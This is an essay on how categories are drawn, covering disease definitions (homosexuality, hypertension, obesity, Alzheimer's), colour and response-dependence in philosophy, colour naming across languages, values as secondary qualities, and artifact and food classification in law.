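Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the proposal to remove homosexuality from the diagnostic manual, argued that a mental disorder must either regularly cause distress or regularly accompany some general impairment in social functioning. Nearly everything else in the manual met this standard, but homosexuality did not, since many gay people were content with their orientation and managed their lives well. Spitzer rejected classing a condition as a disorder merely because it falls short of the best possible functioning, since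 psychiatrists would then also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. He added that removing homosexuality did not mean calling it normal or as valuable as heterosexuality.

Some of this rested on discoveries. Psychiatrists had based their views largely on patients, who were likely to be unhappy. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men who were not in treatment and 30 heterosexual men matched for age, intelligence and education. Experts who didn't know which men were which rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. This was a fact about gay men, whatever psychiatrists believed.

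The standard itself had to be chosen, because no study could show that distress and general impairment are what matter, or that distress caused by other people's hostility shouldn't count. The trustees also kept a diagnosis for people troubled by their orientation, which disappeared only in 1987.

Wakefield's account can accommodate Spitzer's argument, because on that account a dysfunction is not a disorder unless it is harmful. As Kingma notes, Boorse has instead defended the view that homosexuality is a disease, while denying that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. That position is consistent, but in 1973 calling homosexuality a disease had practical consequences, however philosophers defined the word. People had lost jobs and undergone "cures" because of the diagnosis.

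### Blood pressure, 2017

Boorse remarked in 1977 that a textbook might give 95 as the highest normal diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, because people above it fell ill or died more often. Doctors later used 140/90 as the usual threshold for high blood pressure. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered it to 130/80. Paul Muntner and colleagues estimated that this change raised the share of American adults with high blood pressure from about 32 to 46 per cent, or from 72 million to 103 million people, though nobody's blood pressure had changed. Only about four million more people were advised to take drugs, because the guideline made drug treatment at the lower readings depend on a person's overall risk.

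Among people aged 40 to 69, the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease roughly doubles with each 20 mmHg increase in systolic blood pressure (the upper number), starting from about 115. There is no sharp break in risk at 130 or 140, the common cut-offs for diagnosing high blood pressure, like the gap Margot found between Mars and Ceres.

The SPRINT trial had also shown that lowering blood pressure further helps some people. It assigned about 9,400 adults at high risk to keep the upper number of their blood pressure under either 140 or 120. Each year, 2.19 per cent of the under-140 group and 1.65 per cent of the under-120 group had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The difference is 0.54 percentage points, so doctors had to treat about 185 people to the lower target for a year to prevent one event. Fainting and kidney injury were more common in the under-120 group.

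Whether lowering the threshold for high blood pressure is worth it depends on how bad a stroke is compared with fainting, on the cost, and on how people feel about being told they have a disease. European cardiologists had the same evidence as the group that lowered the threshold and kept 140/90 in 2018, though neither group had made a mistake about the body.

The new threshold also fits badly with Boorse's definition. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 to 74 have high blood pressure by the 2017 standard, so it is typical of their reference class. Boorse distinguishes diseases from their causes, so he could say that high blood pressure is a cause of disease and not itself a disease. Doctors generally treat it much the same either way.

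### Obesity, 2025

The American Medical Association's old list of diseases included obesity, and in 2013 the association voted to recognize it as a disease, against the advice of its scientific council. Doctors usually diagnose obesity when a person's body mass index (BMI) is 30 or more. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a muscular athlete can have a BMI above 30 with little body fat.

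In January 2025 a commission of 56 experts, organized by *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, proposed confirming excess fat with a measure besides body mass index, such as waist size, and then dividing obesity into two kinds. In *clinical* obesity, which the commission considers a disease, the fat has already impaired the organs or the person's ability to carry out daily activities. The commission listed 18 signs of this for adults, including breathlessness, heart failure and severe knee pain with stiffness. In *preclinical* obesity, which it does not consider a disease, the organs still work normally but the person has a higher risk of later illness.

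The commission relied on findings that excess fat can damage organs directly, and that some people carry a lot of it for years without such damage. It decided that the disease starts with the damage. That is close to Boorse's view, but the inclusion of daily activities also reflects a concern with how well people live. A 2025 analysis of about 300,000 Americans found that the new measures raised the share with obesity from about 43 to 69 per cent, and that roughly half of those had the clinical kind. The change could therefore increase the number of people counted as having obesity while reducing the number counted as having a disease.

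This matters to people who want drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which reduce weight substantially but are expensive to give to everyone who might benefit. The commission can't change payers' rules, but if payers adopted its categories, a woman with a BMI of 29, a large waist and failing knees would have a stronger claim to treatment, while a man with a BMI of 36 and no impairment might lose cover that his insurer currently bases on BMI. For people like him, the commission recommended advice and monitoring, with drugs if their risk was high enough.

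Payers already use their own categories. In June 2025 the National Health Service in England began offering tirzepatide through general practice, starting with people who had a BMI of at least 40 and at least four of five other conditions, including type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. Knee damage isn't one of the five. The health service was choosing whom to treat first with a limited budget, and an account of what obesity is doesn't determine who should come first. Refusing treatment until an organ has failed could also be a poor way to save money if early treatment prevents the failure.

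### Alzheimer's disease, 2024

Doctors long diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in people with failing memories, and could confirm the diagnosis only after death, by finding deposits of the proteins amyloid and tau in the brain. Scans, spinal fluid tests and now blood tests can detect these changes in living people. In June 2024 a workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association defined the disease by biology alone. Under its criteria, an abnormal result on one of a few core tests is enough for a diagnosis, even if the person has no symptoms.

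Later that year the International Working Group, another panel of specialists, rejected this. It would diagnose the disease only in people who have characteristic symptoms as well as abnormal tests, and describe most people with abnormal tests alone as at risk. It made an exception for people almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of certain rare mutations.

The two groups largely agree on the evidence. Among people with normal cognition, around one in ten have abnormal amyloid at age 50, and more than four in ten do at 90. Under the 2024 definition, a 65-year-old woman and a 90-year-old woman with abnormal amyloid and no other sign of disease both have Alzheimer's disease. Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that the younger woman has about a 29 per cent chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia. The older woman's chance is about 8 per cent, because she will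 probably die of something else first.

Doctors have precedents for both views. They diagnose cancer and type 2 diabetes before the patient feels ill, and on Boorse's account a disease without symptoms is still a disease. But they don't usually say that someone with high cholesterol already has heart disease. Telling a healthy woman of 90 that she has Alzheimer's could frighten her and her family for no benefit, and a younger person given the diagnosis might lose a job or insurance. Because of such risks, the Association's workgroup advised against routinely testing people without symptoms.

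So the disagreement is mainly over how to use the name. Researchers who want to test drugs before the brain is badly damaged have reason to define the disease as starting early, while doctors who have to deliver the diagnosis have reason to define it as starting late. A trial could change the balance by showing that treatment before symptoms prevents dementia, but that result would give people a reason to change the definition only because preventing dementia is valuable.

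### A physiologist with no interest in human welfare

A physiologist who was curious about human bodies but didn't care at all how people fare could still find out what hearts and kidneys do, and would notice that someone with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin while nearly everybody else makes plenty. The difference is so large that any sensible cut-off would sort people the same way. For conditions like this, Boorse's claim that disease is there to be discovered is convincing.

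A physiologist who left out judgements of harm would find the same rising curve of risk with blood pressure as cardiologists do, but would have no reason to mark hypertension at 130. They could predict fractures very well from bone density without using the 2.5 cutoff for osteoporosis. They could also judge function by a goal other than the patient's health, since the bacteria that cause tuberculosis function extremely well in a patient's lung. And they would have no reason to ask gay men whether they were distressed.

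Whether an animal counts as ill can depend on which animals we compare it with. Boorse argues that a hen's health is a biological matter and not an economic one, and that seems right if we compare her with hens in general. But laboured breathing is common among bulldogs, which people have bred to have flat faces. A wheezing bulldog is ill by the standard of dogs in general but may be about average for a bulldog. Vets treat it as ill, perhaps because they think dogs are the proper reference class, but perhaps also because they can see that it is struggling.

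If the physiologist were told which outcomes people fear and what they would put up with to avoid them, the physiologist could probably reproduce most of the lines medicine draws between disease and health. They could then use the category to predict what doctors would do, much as an anthropologist can use a taboo to predict a scandal, though they wouldn't have drawn those lines for themselves.

The parts of the concept that depend on people need not all be value judgements. *Health as a Secondary Property* accepts Kingma's objection and extends it, asking why we should pick out age and sex rather than postcode or make of car, but still denies that disease is value-laden. It treats health as a secondary property, meaning one that, like colour, depends on how things affect us. People might agree about who is healthy because they respond to bodies in similar ways, much as they agree about which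 tomatoes are red, without first deciding what is good for anybody.

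## Colour: categories that depend on the perceiver

Colour is the standard example of a property that depends on how things affect us, and several philosophers have used it as a model for value, but they disagree about what colours are. *Color realism and color science* (Byrne and Hilbert 2003) notes that many colour scientists think tomatoes have no colour and that colour exists only in the viewer's experience. Byrne and Hilbert argue instead that rubies are red and would have been red even if humans had never evolved.

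### Why physics has no category of red things

The human retina has three types of cone cell, and colour vision depends on comparing their responses. Each type absorbs light from a wide range of wavelengths and combines it into a single response. A physicist who measures a light's intensity every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the visible range, gets 31 numbers. The cones reduce these to three, so many physically different lights produce the same three responses and look exactly alike. Colour scientists call such lights metamers. For example, red and green light mixed in the right proportions can look the same as yellow light of a single wavelength, which is how a phone screen shows yellow without any yellow lights.

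Surfaces can be metamers too. Two fabrics may match in a shop and differ in daylight, because the change of light affects them differently. Metamers are probably uncommon among natural objects, but Byrne and Hilbert note that modern dyes and printing produce many near matches. Animals with other eyes would group things differently. Dogs have two types of cone and confuse some things that look different to us. Most birds have four types and can probably distinguish some things that look the same to us.

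Our category of red things doesn't match any category in physics. Tomatoes, rubies and red cars get their colour from different materials, and the light that reaches us from them differs in detail, but it affects human cones in similar ways.

### Does a tomato look red because it is red?

A concept is response-dependent if it applies to whatever produces a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. On this analysis, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

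This statement could be true even if red didn't depend on observers at all. As *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008) explains, a thing is also square if and only if it would look square to normal observers in normal conditions. The difference is supposed to be which side explains the other. Square things look square because they are square, but perhaps red things are red because they look red. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same issue by asking whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

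The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a test for whether our responses determine which things have a property or only detect it. First we describe normal observers and conditions in concrete terms, such as typical eyesight and good light, and not as "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Then we ask whether we could know, without investigating, that things have the property exactly when they look that way to those observers in those conditions. For square we couldn't, since it took experience to learn that well-lit things in plain view usually look the shape they are. If we could for red, that would be a reason to think that our responses determine which things are red.

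It is hard to say who the normal observers are. About one in twelve men of European descent confuse some reds and greens, and we call their vision abnormal mainly because most people see more distinctions. Even people with normal vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no blue or yellow in it, and their choices range from about 490 to 520 nanometres. Kingma's objection to Boorse was that somebody has to choose the group we compare a patient with, and the same problem arises here.

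Byrne and Hilbert make a more basic objection to the response-dependent analysis, that nothing motivates it. Green things tend to look green, but square things tend to look square, and nobody concludes that being square is a matter of looking square. They think colours are physical properties, namely types of reflectance. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. A tomato's reflectance stays the same when we take it from a sunny garden into a kitchen, and its apparent colour stays roughly the same too. Metamers don't refute this view, because a colour is a set of reflectances, and two quite different reflectances can belong to the same set.

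Byrne and Hilbert admit that these sets are "quite uninteresting" to physicists, or to anyone else who isn't concerned with how humans react, but they deny that this makes the sets unreal. They compare the sets to the Standard Observer, figures that an international commission adopted in 1931 to summarize how people match colours. It assigns three coordinates to any reflectance under a given light. The figures came from experiments on people, but once we have them, whether two rubies have the same coordinates doesn't depend on anyone existing to look at them.

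Critics reply that colours are related in ways that reflectances are not. Purple is more like blue than like green, but the reflectance curves of purple, blue and green objects are not related in this way. Similarly, every orange is somewhat red and somewhat yellow, while there is a yellow with no red or green in it. Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents each surface as having proportions of four basic hues. A tomato might look 80 per cent red and 20 per cent yellow, and a purple plum 55 per cent red and 45 per cent blue. Purple is then like blue because both have a lot of blue in them. This explains the similarities, though it relies heavily on how the visual system encodes colour.

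One answer to the comparison with squares is that we can check a shape by touch or with a ruler, and shape affects what things do. A square peg won't fit a round hole of the same width, whoever is looking. Redness has few effects of this kind except on creatures that see it. This gives us a reason to mention perceivers when explaining red but not when explaining square, though it doesn't prove that red is response-dependent.

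The two accounts differ on what would be left of colour categories without us. On the response-dependent account, being red consists in producing a certain response in perceivers. On Byrne and Hilbert's account, red is closer to a case of selection, because the reflectance types exist anyway and human eyes determine which of them get names. It is an extreme case, though, because nobody would pick out this set of reflectances without an interest in human vision.

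### How languages divide up the colours

People with the same kind of eyes can have different colour categories. The range of visible colours is continuous, and languages divide it into different numbers of parts. English has eleven basic colour words, including separate ones for green and blue, but *Color naming in Tsimane’–Spanish bilinguals* notes that speakers of Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon, tend to use one word for both.

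The best evidence comes from the World Color Survey. In the late 1970s, its fieldworkers interviewed speakers of 110 languages, most of them unwritten, usually about 25 people per language. They asked each person to name the colour of 330 chips, one at a time, and to choose the best example of each colour word. According to *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, 320 of the chips covered 40 evenly spaced hues at eight levels of lightness. The other ten ran from white through grey to black.

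The languages had very different numbers of colour words, but they tended to put the boundaries between colours in similar places. In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tested whether this was an accident by shifting each language's system of categories around the circle of hues, without changing the number or shapes of the categories. For most languages, the real system grouped similar colours together better than any shifted version.

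Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain the pattern as a compromise between keeping a vocabulary simple and being understood. They analysed the survey together with data from American English and measured each vocabulary in two ways.

- Complexity is how much information a speaker's words carry about the colours the speaker has in mind, in bits. Four words with sharp boundaries, each used equally often, carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A separate word for every chip, again used equally often, would carry about 8.4.
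- Accuracy is how much a word tells the listener about the actual colour, given that the speaker perceives and remembers it imperfectly.

An efficient vocabulary is as accurate as any vocabulary of the same complexity can be. Mathematically, it minimizes

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

where I(M;W) is the complexity, I(W;U) is the accuracy, and β is a number that says how much accuracy is worth. A low β favours a few broad categories and a high one favours many narrow ones, so a language with four colour words and a language with eleven can both be efficient. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the real vocabularies came close to the theoretical limit, and that the best possible systems looked much like the real ones. Languages differed mainly in how much complexity they accepted.

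The calculation depends on humans in two ways. It measures similarity between colours as humans perceive it, so the same calculation for birds would produce different words. It also needs an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour. Nobody has recorded that directly, and Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred it largely from the naming data, which makes the good fit a little less impressive.

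Edward Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, studied those needs more directly. Using the same survey, they calculated how uncertain a listener would be, on average, about which chip was meant after hearing its name. In every language, names left less uncertainty for warm colours (reds and yellows) than for cool ones (blues and greens). They then analysed about 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main objects. The objects tended to be warm-coloured and the backgrounds cool. Their explanation is that people mostly want to talk about objects, such as fruit, animals and other people, and seldom need to specify a patch of sky or leaves.

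Among people tested in Bolivia and the United States, Tsimane' speakers' colour words were less informative than those of Spanish or English speakers. Tsimane' speakers were also less likely to mention colour when describing familiar objects, but they used colour words more for artificially coloured ones. This makes sense if colour words are most useful for telling apart things that are otherwise alike. People rarely need to specify the colour of a cucumber, but they may need colour to pick out one of several otherwise identical cups.

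The explanation based on objects is still open to question. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), also by Zaslavsky and colleagues, compared several estimates of how often people need each colour. Estimates based on the visual environment predicted naming less well than those based on how people use colour words or on the structure of the vocabularies. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colours and emotions, points out that people can detect smaller physical differences among warm colours than among cool ones, so perception may also explain part of the difference between the two groups.

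Individual speakers can also differ a lot in how they name colours. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, report that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many of the test colours unnamed and often disagreed about the rest. Yet the group's answers taken together roughly matched the colour categories common in other languages. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, offer a possible explanation of how groups develop efficient vocabularies. In their simulations, neural networks learned colour words from earlier learners and used them to communicate. Learning and communication together produced efficient, human-like vocabularies more clearly than either did alone.

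### Values as something like colours

In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be very strange properties, since merely recognizing one would have to motivate people to pursue it. John McDowell's *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) answers that Mackie was modelling objective values on properties like shape. Colours are properties of things, and we can be wrong about them, but we can't explain what red is without mentioning how it looks. If that is no reason to deny that tomatoes are red, then needing to mention our reactions to explain cruelty is no reason to deny that some acts are cruel.

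*Projection and Truth in Ethics* (McDowell 1988) uses the example of humour. People laugh from embarrassment as well as amusement, and it may be impossible to say which laughter is amusement without saying that it involves finding something funny. That would be a problem for the view that people laugh at things and then treat "funny" as a property of the things themselves. McDowell suggests that in such cases neither the property nor the response comes first. David Wiggins made a similar proposal in 1987, in which a value and the feeling appropriate to it develop together as people learn to make finer distinctions and correct one another's reactions.

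*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) discusses more explicit definitions. Lewis holds, roughly, that values are the things we would value under ideal conditions, which are those in which we imagine as fully as we can what it would be like to have them. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would go away doesn't value the drug. "We" means the speaker and people like the speaker in the relevant ways. Johnston relies less on what we happen to desire, and says that a thing is valuable if reason favours valuing it.

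In his paper, Michael Smith explains why such definitions are attractive. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and they also seem to motivate people. But on the view usually associated with David Hume, motivation requires a desire, and no belief has to come with a desire. If believing that something is right means believing that we would want it under suitable conditions, it isn't surprising that people who believe something is right usually want it.

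### If our responses changed

"Normal observers" could mean whoever is normal at the time, or people as we actually are now. Philosophers call the second version rigid because it keeps the same observers as the standard even when we imagine a world where everyone is different. The table shows what each version implies in two imaginary cases. Yates discusses both cases, the second of which comes from the philosopher Simon Blackburn.

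| What changes | Normal observers, whoever they turn out to be | Observers as we actually are |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery makes everyone see red things as green and green things as red | Grass becomes red | Grass is still green but looks red |
| Everyone comes to approve of cruelty to animals | Cruelty to animals becomes good | Cruelty to animals is still bad |

Many people prefer the second column in both cases. Yates accepts the first for colour but is less sure about accepting it for value. Blackburn argues that if everyone came to think cruelty permissible, the only conclusion would be that "everyone has deteriorated". People whose eyes had changed might find it harder to pick ripe strawberries, but they would not have become worse people.

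The rigid version gives the right answer about cruelty, but Lewis doubted that it removes the worry. We might have valued "seasickness and petty sleaze". People who did would use the word "value" just as we do, and would fix it to their own responses as firmly as we fix it to ours. So under the rigid version, each group can say that the other is wrong.

It also makes genuine disagreement hard to explain. People on another planet might approve of acts for their good consequences, while we approve of acts done from duty. If each group's word "good" refers to whatever its own members approve of, the two groups seem to disagree but only mean different things. The philosopher Mark LeBar replies that if a difference in temperament justifies the difference in judgement, it would be chauvinistic to insist on our own responses as the standard, and if it doesn't, the other group's judgements needn't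 worry us.

Peter Railton thinks "good" is more like "bitter" than "red". We readily accept that a food can be bitter to one species and sweet to another, and Railton would say in the same way that some things are good for one population and not for another. This handles differences between populations better than the comparison with red does, but it implies that cruelty to animals is good for any population that approves of it.

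Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that the rigid version isn't really response-dependent. Suppose that we disapprove, under the specified conditions, of exactly those acts that fail to maximize happiness. If our present responses permanently fix the meaning of "wrong", then wrongness just is the failure to maximize happiness, and an act with that property would be wrong whatever anybody felt about it. Vallentyne compares this to water. People might have picked out water as the clear stuff in rivers, but they were referring to H₂O, which would still be water if something else flowed in the rivers. Human responses would then only settle what "wrong" refers to, as cooks settled what "onion" refers to, though whatever unites the wrong acts may be much more complicated than a chemical formula.

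### Blackburn's other objections

Blackburn thinks the analogy between colour and value fails in several more ways. We know a good deal about how eyes detect colour, but no organ detects values. If two acts are alike in every other respect, they can't differ in value, and anyone who denied this would seem not to understand moral words. Things with the same physical surface also have the same colour, but we learned that by studying the world. And people can see colours perfectly well without caring about them, but it is odd to imagine a society that always recognized cruelty and didn't care about it at all.

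McDowell accepts some of these differences. A value merits a certain response, whereas a red thing merely causes us to see red. Danger is a useful comparison, because a dangerous thing is one that it makes sense to fear, whether or not a particular person does. So if everyone came to approve of cruelty, McDowell could say that cruelty didn't merit their approval. Smith adds that Lewis was right not to rest the dispositional theory on a close analogy with colour. If so, Blackburn's list is less damaging.

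López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell still has to choose between defending realism about values and answering Mackie. On the rigid version, people with different responses might not want what is really valuable, so the connection between value and motivation seems accidental. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, replies that Mackie's target was only the idea that anyone who *recognized* a value would be motivated by it. People who had lost the ability to recognize values would not be a counterexample to that idea, just as the fact that our eyes are sensitive to wavelength only by chance doesn't make colours unreal.

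McDowell's account appeals to what deserves approval, and "deserves" is itself an evaluative word. The original definition was meant to explain value in terms of responses that a psychologist could study. McDowell's account can't do that, and doesn't aim to. On this account, a psychologist could find out what people approve of and still not know which things merit approval.

### An alien who learns what we call red

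Suppose an alien had no eyes like ours but could measure how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. At first it would have no reason to group tomatoes, rubies and fire engines. But it could show people the 330 chips, record the colour names they use, measure how the three types of cone respond, and build a formula like the Standard Observer. The formula would also need to account for an object's surroundings, since the same surface can look brown against a light background and orange against a dark one.

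The alien could then tell us which paints would match and which fruit we would call red, including fruit that no human had seen. It might well do this better than a colour-blind person. Language models trained only on text are a partial real example, since they learn colour words without seeing anything. The alien would not know what red looks like, at least not from experience, but this need not affect how it classified things.

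If human eyes changed, the alien could collect new data and revise its formula so that "red" covered whatever looked red to the changed humans, or it could keep the old formula and report that red things no longer looked red. Both would be reasonable. The new formula would be better for talking to living people, and the old one for reading books written before the change.

An alien could learn the word "cruel" much as it could learn a colour word, by recording which acts we call cruel and looking for what they have in common. But people change their minds about cruelty after argument, and they sometimes decide that a whole society was wrong about it, as many now think about bear-baiting. The alien would therefore also have to learn how we correct our reactions. It might manage that, but on McDowell's view it would still not recognize cruelty as we do unless it also saw a reason not to be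 cruel. Someone who thinks of cruelty as Byrne and Hilbert think of red could say that the alien had found the property we are talking about but had no objection to it.

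## Tools, foods and other categories defined by use

An alien would have to study human eyes to learn which things people call red, and find out how people use things to learn which ones they call chairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object intentionally made for some purpose. Many words for artifacts name the purpose, and *Produced to Use* lists "screwdriver", "computer" and "paperclip" among its examples. Some philosophers conclude that an artifact's function is its essence, meaning what makes it the kind of thing it is. But an artifact's maker and its users can have different purposes, and philosophers disagree about whose counts.

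### What makes something a chair

One answer is that an artifact's kind depends on what its maker intended. Kelemen and Carey (2007) argue that adults understand artifacts through a "design stance", in which we assume that a designer made the object to do something and that this intended function explains its shape, possible uses and kind. The psychologist Paul Bloom has a similar view that doesn't mention function. For Bloom, a chair is roughly something that somebody successfully made with the intention that it be the same kind of thing as existing chairs.

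As Koslicki explains it, the philosopher Amie Thomasson's account also requires that the maker's intention largely succeed and that the maker's idea of a chair largely match that of earlier chair makers, if there were any. So chair makers can't all be badly wrong about what chairs are, because their ideas help determine what counts as one, though doctors could all be wrong about scurvy. Thomasson (2003) contrasts artifacts in this way with the realist picture of kinds, on which a kind's nature doesn't depend on what people believe and everyone could be ignorant of it.

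Ruth Millikan and Crawford Elder look instead at the history of copying. On Millikan's account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led people to keep copying them. This resembles Wakefield's account of the functions of bodily mechanisms, with copying in place of natural selection. A carpenter might copy the backward slant of a chair's rear legs without knowing that it stops the chair from tipping over. If people copied chairs with slanted legs because they were stable, the function of the slant is stability, even though this carpenter never intended it. The first chair wasn't a copy of anything, so Millikan says it gets its function from its maker's intention, which means her account needs intentions too.

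A third view is that a chair is whatever people use as one. This view has trouble with a chair that goes from the factory to a warehouse and then to a landfill without anyone sitting on it. It is plainly a chair, and the other two accounts explain why. A defender could say that a chair only has to be available for sitting, but then a tree stump at a picnic site seems to qualify, and most people would call it a seat, not a chair.

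The accounts disagree more sharply about a fishing boat whose owner moors it for good and serves drinks on the deck. It is a boat by its builder's intention, and also by its copying history, since its hull has its shape because earlier hulls of that shape stayed afloat. By its present use it is a bar. If the owner then replaces the engine with a counter and taps, all three accounts can call it a bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can make an artifact by modifying another one, so the owner has now made a bar out of a boat, and the counter is a copy of other counters. The accounts may still disagree about whether it has stopped being a boat.

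Judges have had to decide similar cases. In 2013 the US Supreme Court considered whether Fane Lozman's floating home in Florida was a "vessel", which would bring it under maritime law. Tugs had towed it, but it had no engine or rudder. The court applied a test that combines design and use, and ruled that the home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer looking at its physical features and activities wouldn't think it was designed to carry people or things over water.

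Güngör (2023) argues that every account that relies on a single criterion runs into problems, and that we need a responsible form of pluralism about artifacts. The boat example supports this. A maritime museum has reason to care how the builder made it, while an official who issues alcohol licences has reason to care what happens on the deck at night. Whether people *ordinarily* think in one of these ways is a separate question, which psychologists can test. In 2001 Adee Matan and Susan Carey told people about objects that one person made for one purpose, such as making tea, and another person used for a different one, such as watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds usually classified the objects by their original purpose, but four-year-olds did not do so reliably.

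### Sixty containers in three languages

Even if we knew whose purpose counts, that purpose might not determine which things share a name. In 1999 Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked speakers of American English, Chinese and Argentine Spanish to name 60 common containers, such as bottles, jars and tubs, from photographs. The participants also sorted the photographs into piles by physical similarity, function or overall similarity.

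English speakers mostly used seven names for the 60 containers, Chinese speakers five and Spanish speakers fifteen. One Chinese word covered 40 of the containers, including most of those that English speakers divided between "bottle" and "jar". But the three groups sorted the photographs into much the same piles, so they agreed far more about which containers were alike than about which ones should share a name. Ameel, Storms and colleagues later found the same pattern among Dutch- and French-speaking Belgians, who live in one country and presumably buy many of the same products.

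Malt and colleagues suggest that history explains much of the difference. People often name a new container after an older one that it resembles, so its name depends on which containers a community already had and what it called them. Someone may call a plastic shampoo container a bottle because it replaced a glass bottle, even if it looks more like a jar.

Purpose doesn't fully define an ordinary artifact category. Chairs, stools and sofas are all for sitting on, so knowing their purpose doesn't tell an outsider where English speakers divide them. The outsider also has to learn the local convention. Following it doesn't require wanting anything in particular, and people can learn it from examples, as they do when they learn a second language.

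### Why tea isn't water

Use also affects words that seem to belong to chemistry. Philosophers often treat water as a natural kind whose essence is H₂O. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested whether ordinary speakers use the word that way. In four experiments with 159 undergraduates, Malt asked how much H₂O there was in various liquids that people do and don't call water. If people reserved "water" for liquids with enough H₂O, the liquids they call water should have received higher estimates. But on average the students estimated that tea, which people don't call water, was 91 per cent H₂O and that salt water was 83 per cent.

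The students' figures were wrong, since ordinary tea is more than 99 per cent water and seawater about 96.5. This doesn't affect the result, because the study was about how people's beliefs guide their use of the word. Malt found signs that a liquid's use, location and source also matter. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives an example of two liquids that differ in source but may have the same composition. If we dip a tea bag into a cup of water, the cup contains tea. If the waterworks put tea leaves into the reservoir to purify it, a cup filled from the tap contains water, though a chemist might find no difference between the two.

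Malt also found evidence of a narrower sense of "water" that does follow chemistry. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, examined this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, a liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical structure. Putnam thought it obvious that this liquid is not water. Tobia and colleagues gave online participants a choice of three statements. Among those who had understood the story, 25 per cent said that the liquid wasn't water, 21 per cent said that it was, and 54 per cent said that it was water in one sense but, in another, not truly water at all. When the liquid didn't look like water either, 81 per cent said it was not water.

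Undecided people tend to choose a compromise, so the 54 per cent may be somewhat inflated. Still, the result fits how people talk. A cook who needs something to boil pasta in and a chemist who needs a pure solvent both ask for water, but salty tap water would suit only the cook. Tobia and colleagues suggest that people rely on whichever criterion suits the situation, and found that a scientific setting moved participants towards the chemical criterion.

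### Tomatoes and Jaffa Cakes

In the spring of 1886 the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables but none on fruit. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the duty, and the family sued to get it back. According to the opinion on FindLaw, their lawyer read dictionary definitions of "fruit" and called two witnesses who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years. One testified that the trade used "fruit" only for plants, or parts of plants, that contain the seeds.

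The Supreme Court decided for Hedden in 1893. The judges accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, like a cucumber or a pea. But they held that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in commerce and so kept their ordinary meanings. Because people usually serve tomatoes with the main part of dinner and not "as dessert", the court classed them as vegetables. In 1947 a US customs court applied similar reasoning to rhubarb, a leaf stalk, and classed it as a fruit because Americans mostly ate it in desserts.

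As with the inspection fee on whale oil, the judges could instead have asked what the tariff was for. Tariffs then protected American producers as well as raising money, so the question would have been whether tomatoes from the West Indies competed with American crops, and the ruling could have been the same.

In 1991 a British tribunal had to decide whether a Jaffa Cake, a small round of sponge topped with orange jelly and chocolate, is a cake or a biscuit. Cakes are free of value added tax even if they are covered in chocolate, but chocolate-covered biscuits are taxed at the standard rate. The tax authorities had always treated Jaffa Cakes as cakes, then reclassified them as biscuits, and the manufacturer appealed. *VAT Food*, an internal manual of the tax authority HMRC, lists what the tribunal considered. The sponge mixture was that of a traditional cake, the texture was soft, and stale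 Jaffa Cakes go hard, as cakes do, while stale biscuits go soft. But Jaffa Cakes were the size of biscuits, shops sold them beside biscuits in similar packets, and people ate them with their fingers. The tribunal gave little weight to the name and decided that Jaffa Cakes had enough of the characteristics of cakes to count as cakes.

The purpose of the law did not help much here. Parliament presumably taxed chocolate biscuits because they are a luxury, but chocolate cake is no more necessary, and cakes and biscuits don't have clearly different purposes. The tribunal had to weigh a list of features without a rule for ranking them. A later tribunal did much the same with Snowballs, a marshmallow sweet covered in coconut. According to vLex's *Lees of Scotland Ltd; Thomas Tunnock Ltd*, it asked whether Snowballs had enough of the characteristics of what an ordinary person would consider a cake,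 and found that they did.

Use and design can also conflict in tax law. Another part of the same rules treats as confectionery any sweetened prepared food that people normally eat with their fingers. Tax Adviser's *Marshmallow pies* describes a 2026 case under this rule about "Mega Marshmallows", large marshmallows marketed for roasting. On a maker's-intention view, it matters that they were made to be cooked, but the wording of the law focuses on what customers do with them.

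### The non-smoker and the ashtray

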